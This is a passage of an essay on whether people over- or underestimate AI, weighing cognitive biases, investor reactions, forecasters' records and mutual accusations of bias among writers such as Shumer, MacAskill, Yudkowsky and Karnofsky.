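Nobody has measured how large either bias is in people's judgments about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) reviewed the cognitive biases that might affect these judgments and found that many could skew them in either direction. People tend to judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, so a film about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous and a cheerful one could make it seem safer. Nobody can remember a human extinction, which may make that risk seem smaller than it is. People also give too little weight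 to base rates, which could lead them to expect too much or too little of an AI project. Davies and Roy-Stang mostly suggest experiments to test these effects on opinions about AI, so their review doesn't show which way people err overall.

### What investors and the public expect

Share prices might show what people with money at stake believe. Shumer wrote in February 2026 that fear of AI had wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a week. If so, his comparison with Covid-19 fits badly, because investors had already reacted to AI, whereas in mid-February 2020 they were still ignoring the virus.

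The fall in share prices doesn't show that investors were biased in either direction. Suppose a software company's shares drop from £100 to £90. Investors may think there is a 10% chance that AI will make the company worthless, or they may be sure that it will lose a tenth of its profits. The price is the same in both cases, but only the first belief includes a chance of anything like a historical break. Investors may have been right to sell, or they may have panicked. Augenblick and colleagues' test for excessive price swings can't settle this from one week's fall, because it needs many bets whose outcomes are known.

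Shumer's claim about the public is even harder to assess. He says there is an enormous gap between what people think AI can do and what it can do, partly because most people use free versions that are more than a year out of date. That could explain a gap, but he cites no survey showing that one exists. The essay's 70 million views don't show what its readers believed either, since people share warnings they find absurd as well as ones they find convincing.

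In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill had the impression that many of the longtermists he knew, people who give great weight to the distant future, would put the chance that this is the most influential century ever at more than 30%. By his own prior, that is a huge overestimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, by contrast, gave forecasts for a programming benchmark that were far too low. Neither group is a sample of the public, and they were answering very different questions.

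Thompson's figures on growth and unemployment are evidence against a collapse of office work in early 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2040, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy by then could also have expected normal figures in 2026.

### Accusing the other side

Writers on AI see bias in both directions. MacAskill suspects that people who worry about extinction, himself included, overstate the risk. Yudkowsky thinks that experts who say general AI is far off are often saying what sounds respectable. Shumer writes that anyone who still thinks AI has stalled hasn't tried the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. Shumer may have an incentive to overstate AI's progress, since he runs an AI company and recommends that readers follow him on social media to learn which model is best.

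These explanations may all be true, but none of them shows that a belief is false. A nervous flyer who thinks something is wrong with the plane will occasionally be right. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to opening a factual argument by speculating about the other side's motives, because when everyone does it, discussion of the facts suffers.

Proving that someone is biased only gives a listener reason to set aside that person's arguments and return to the prior. MacAskill's prior is practically zero, but someone who discards every argument about Karnofsky's question is still left with a 13% chance of general AI by 2060, which is hardly reassuring. Much of the disagreement about bias is therefore about which question to ask and which base rate to use.

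Karnofsky suggests being suspicious of any reasoning that would lead people in the most important century to conclude that they weren't in it. Treating other people's calm as a sign that disaster is near deserves equal suspicion, because both ways of reasoning give the same answer whatever is happening. Someone who took calm as a warning would have expected disaster in almost every decade.

Bias can be a reason to check a claim more closely. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not published the code or logs or checked whether the agents had copied existing software. They also warned against dismissing such demonstrations as advertising, and counted this one as further evidence that agents can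 work for long periods without getting stuck.
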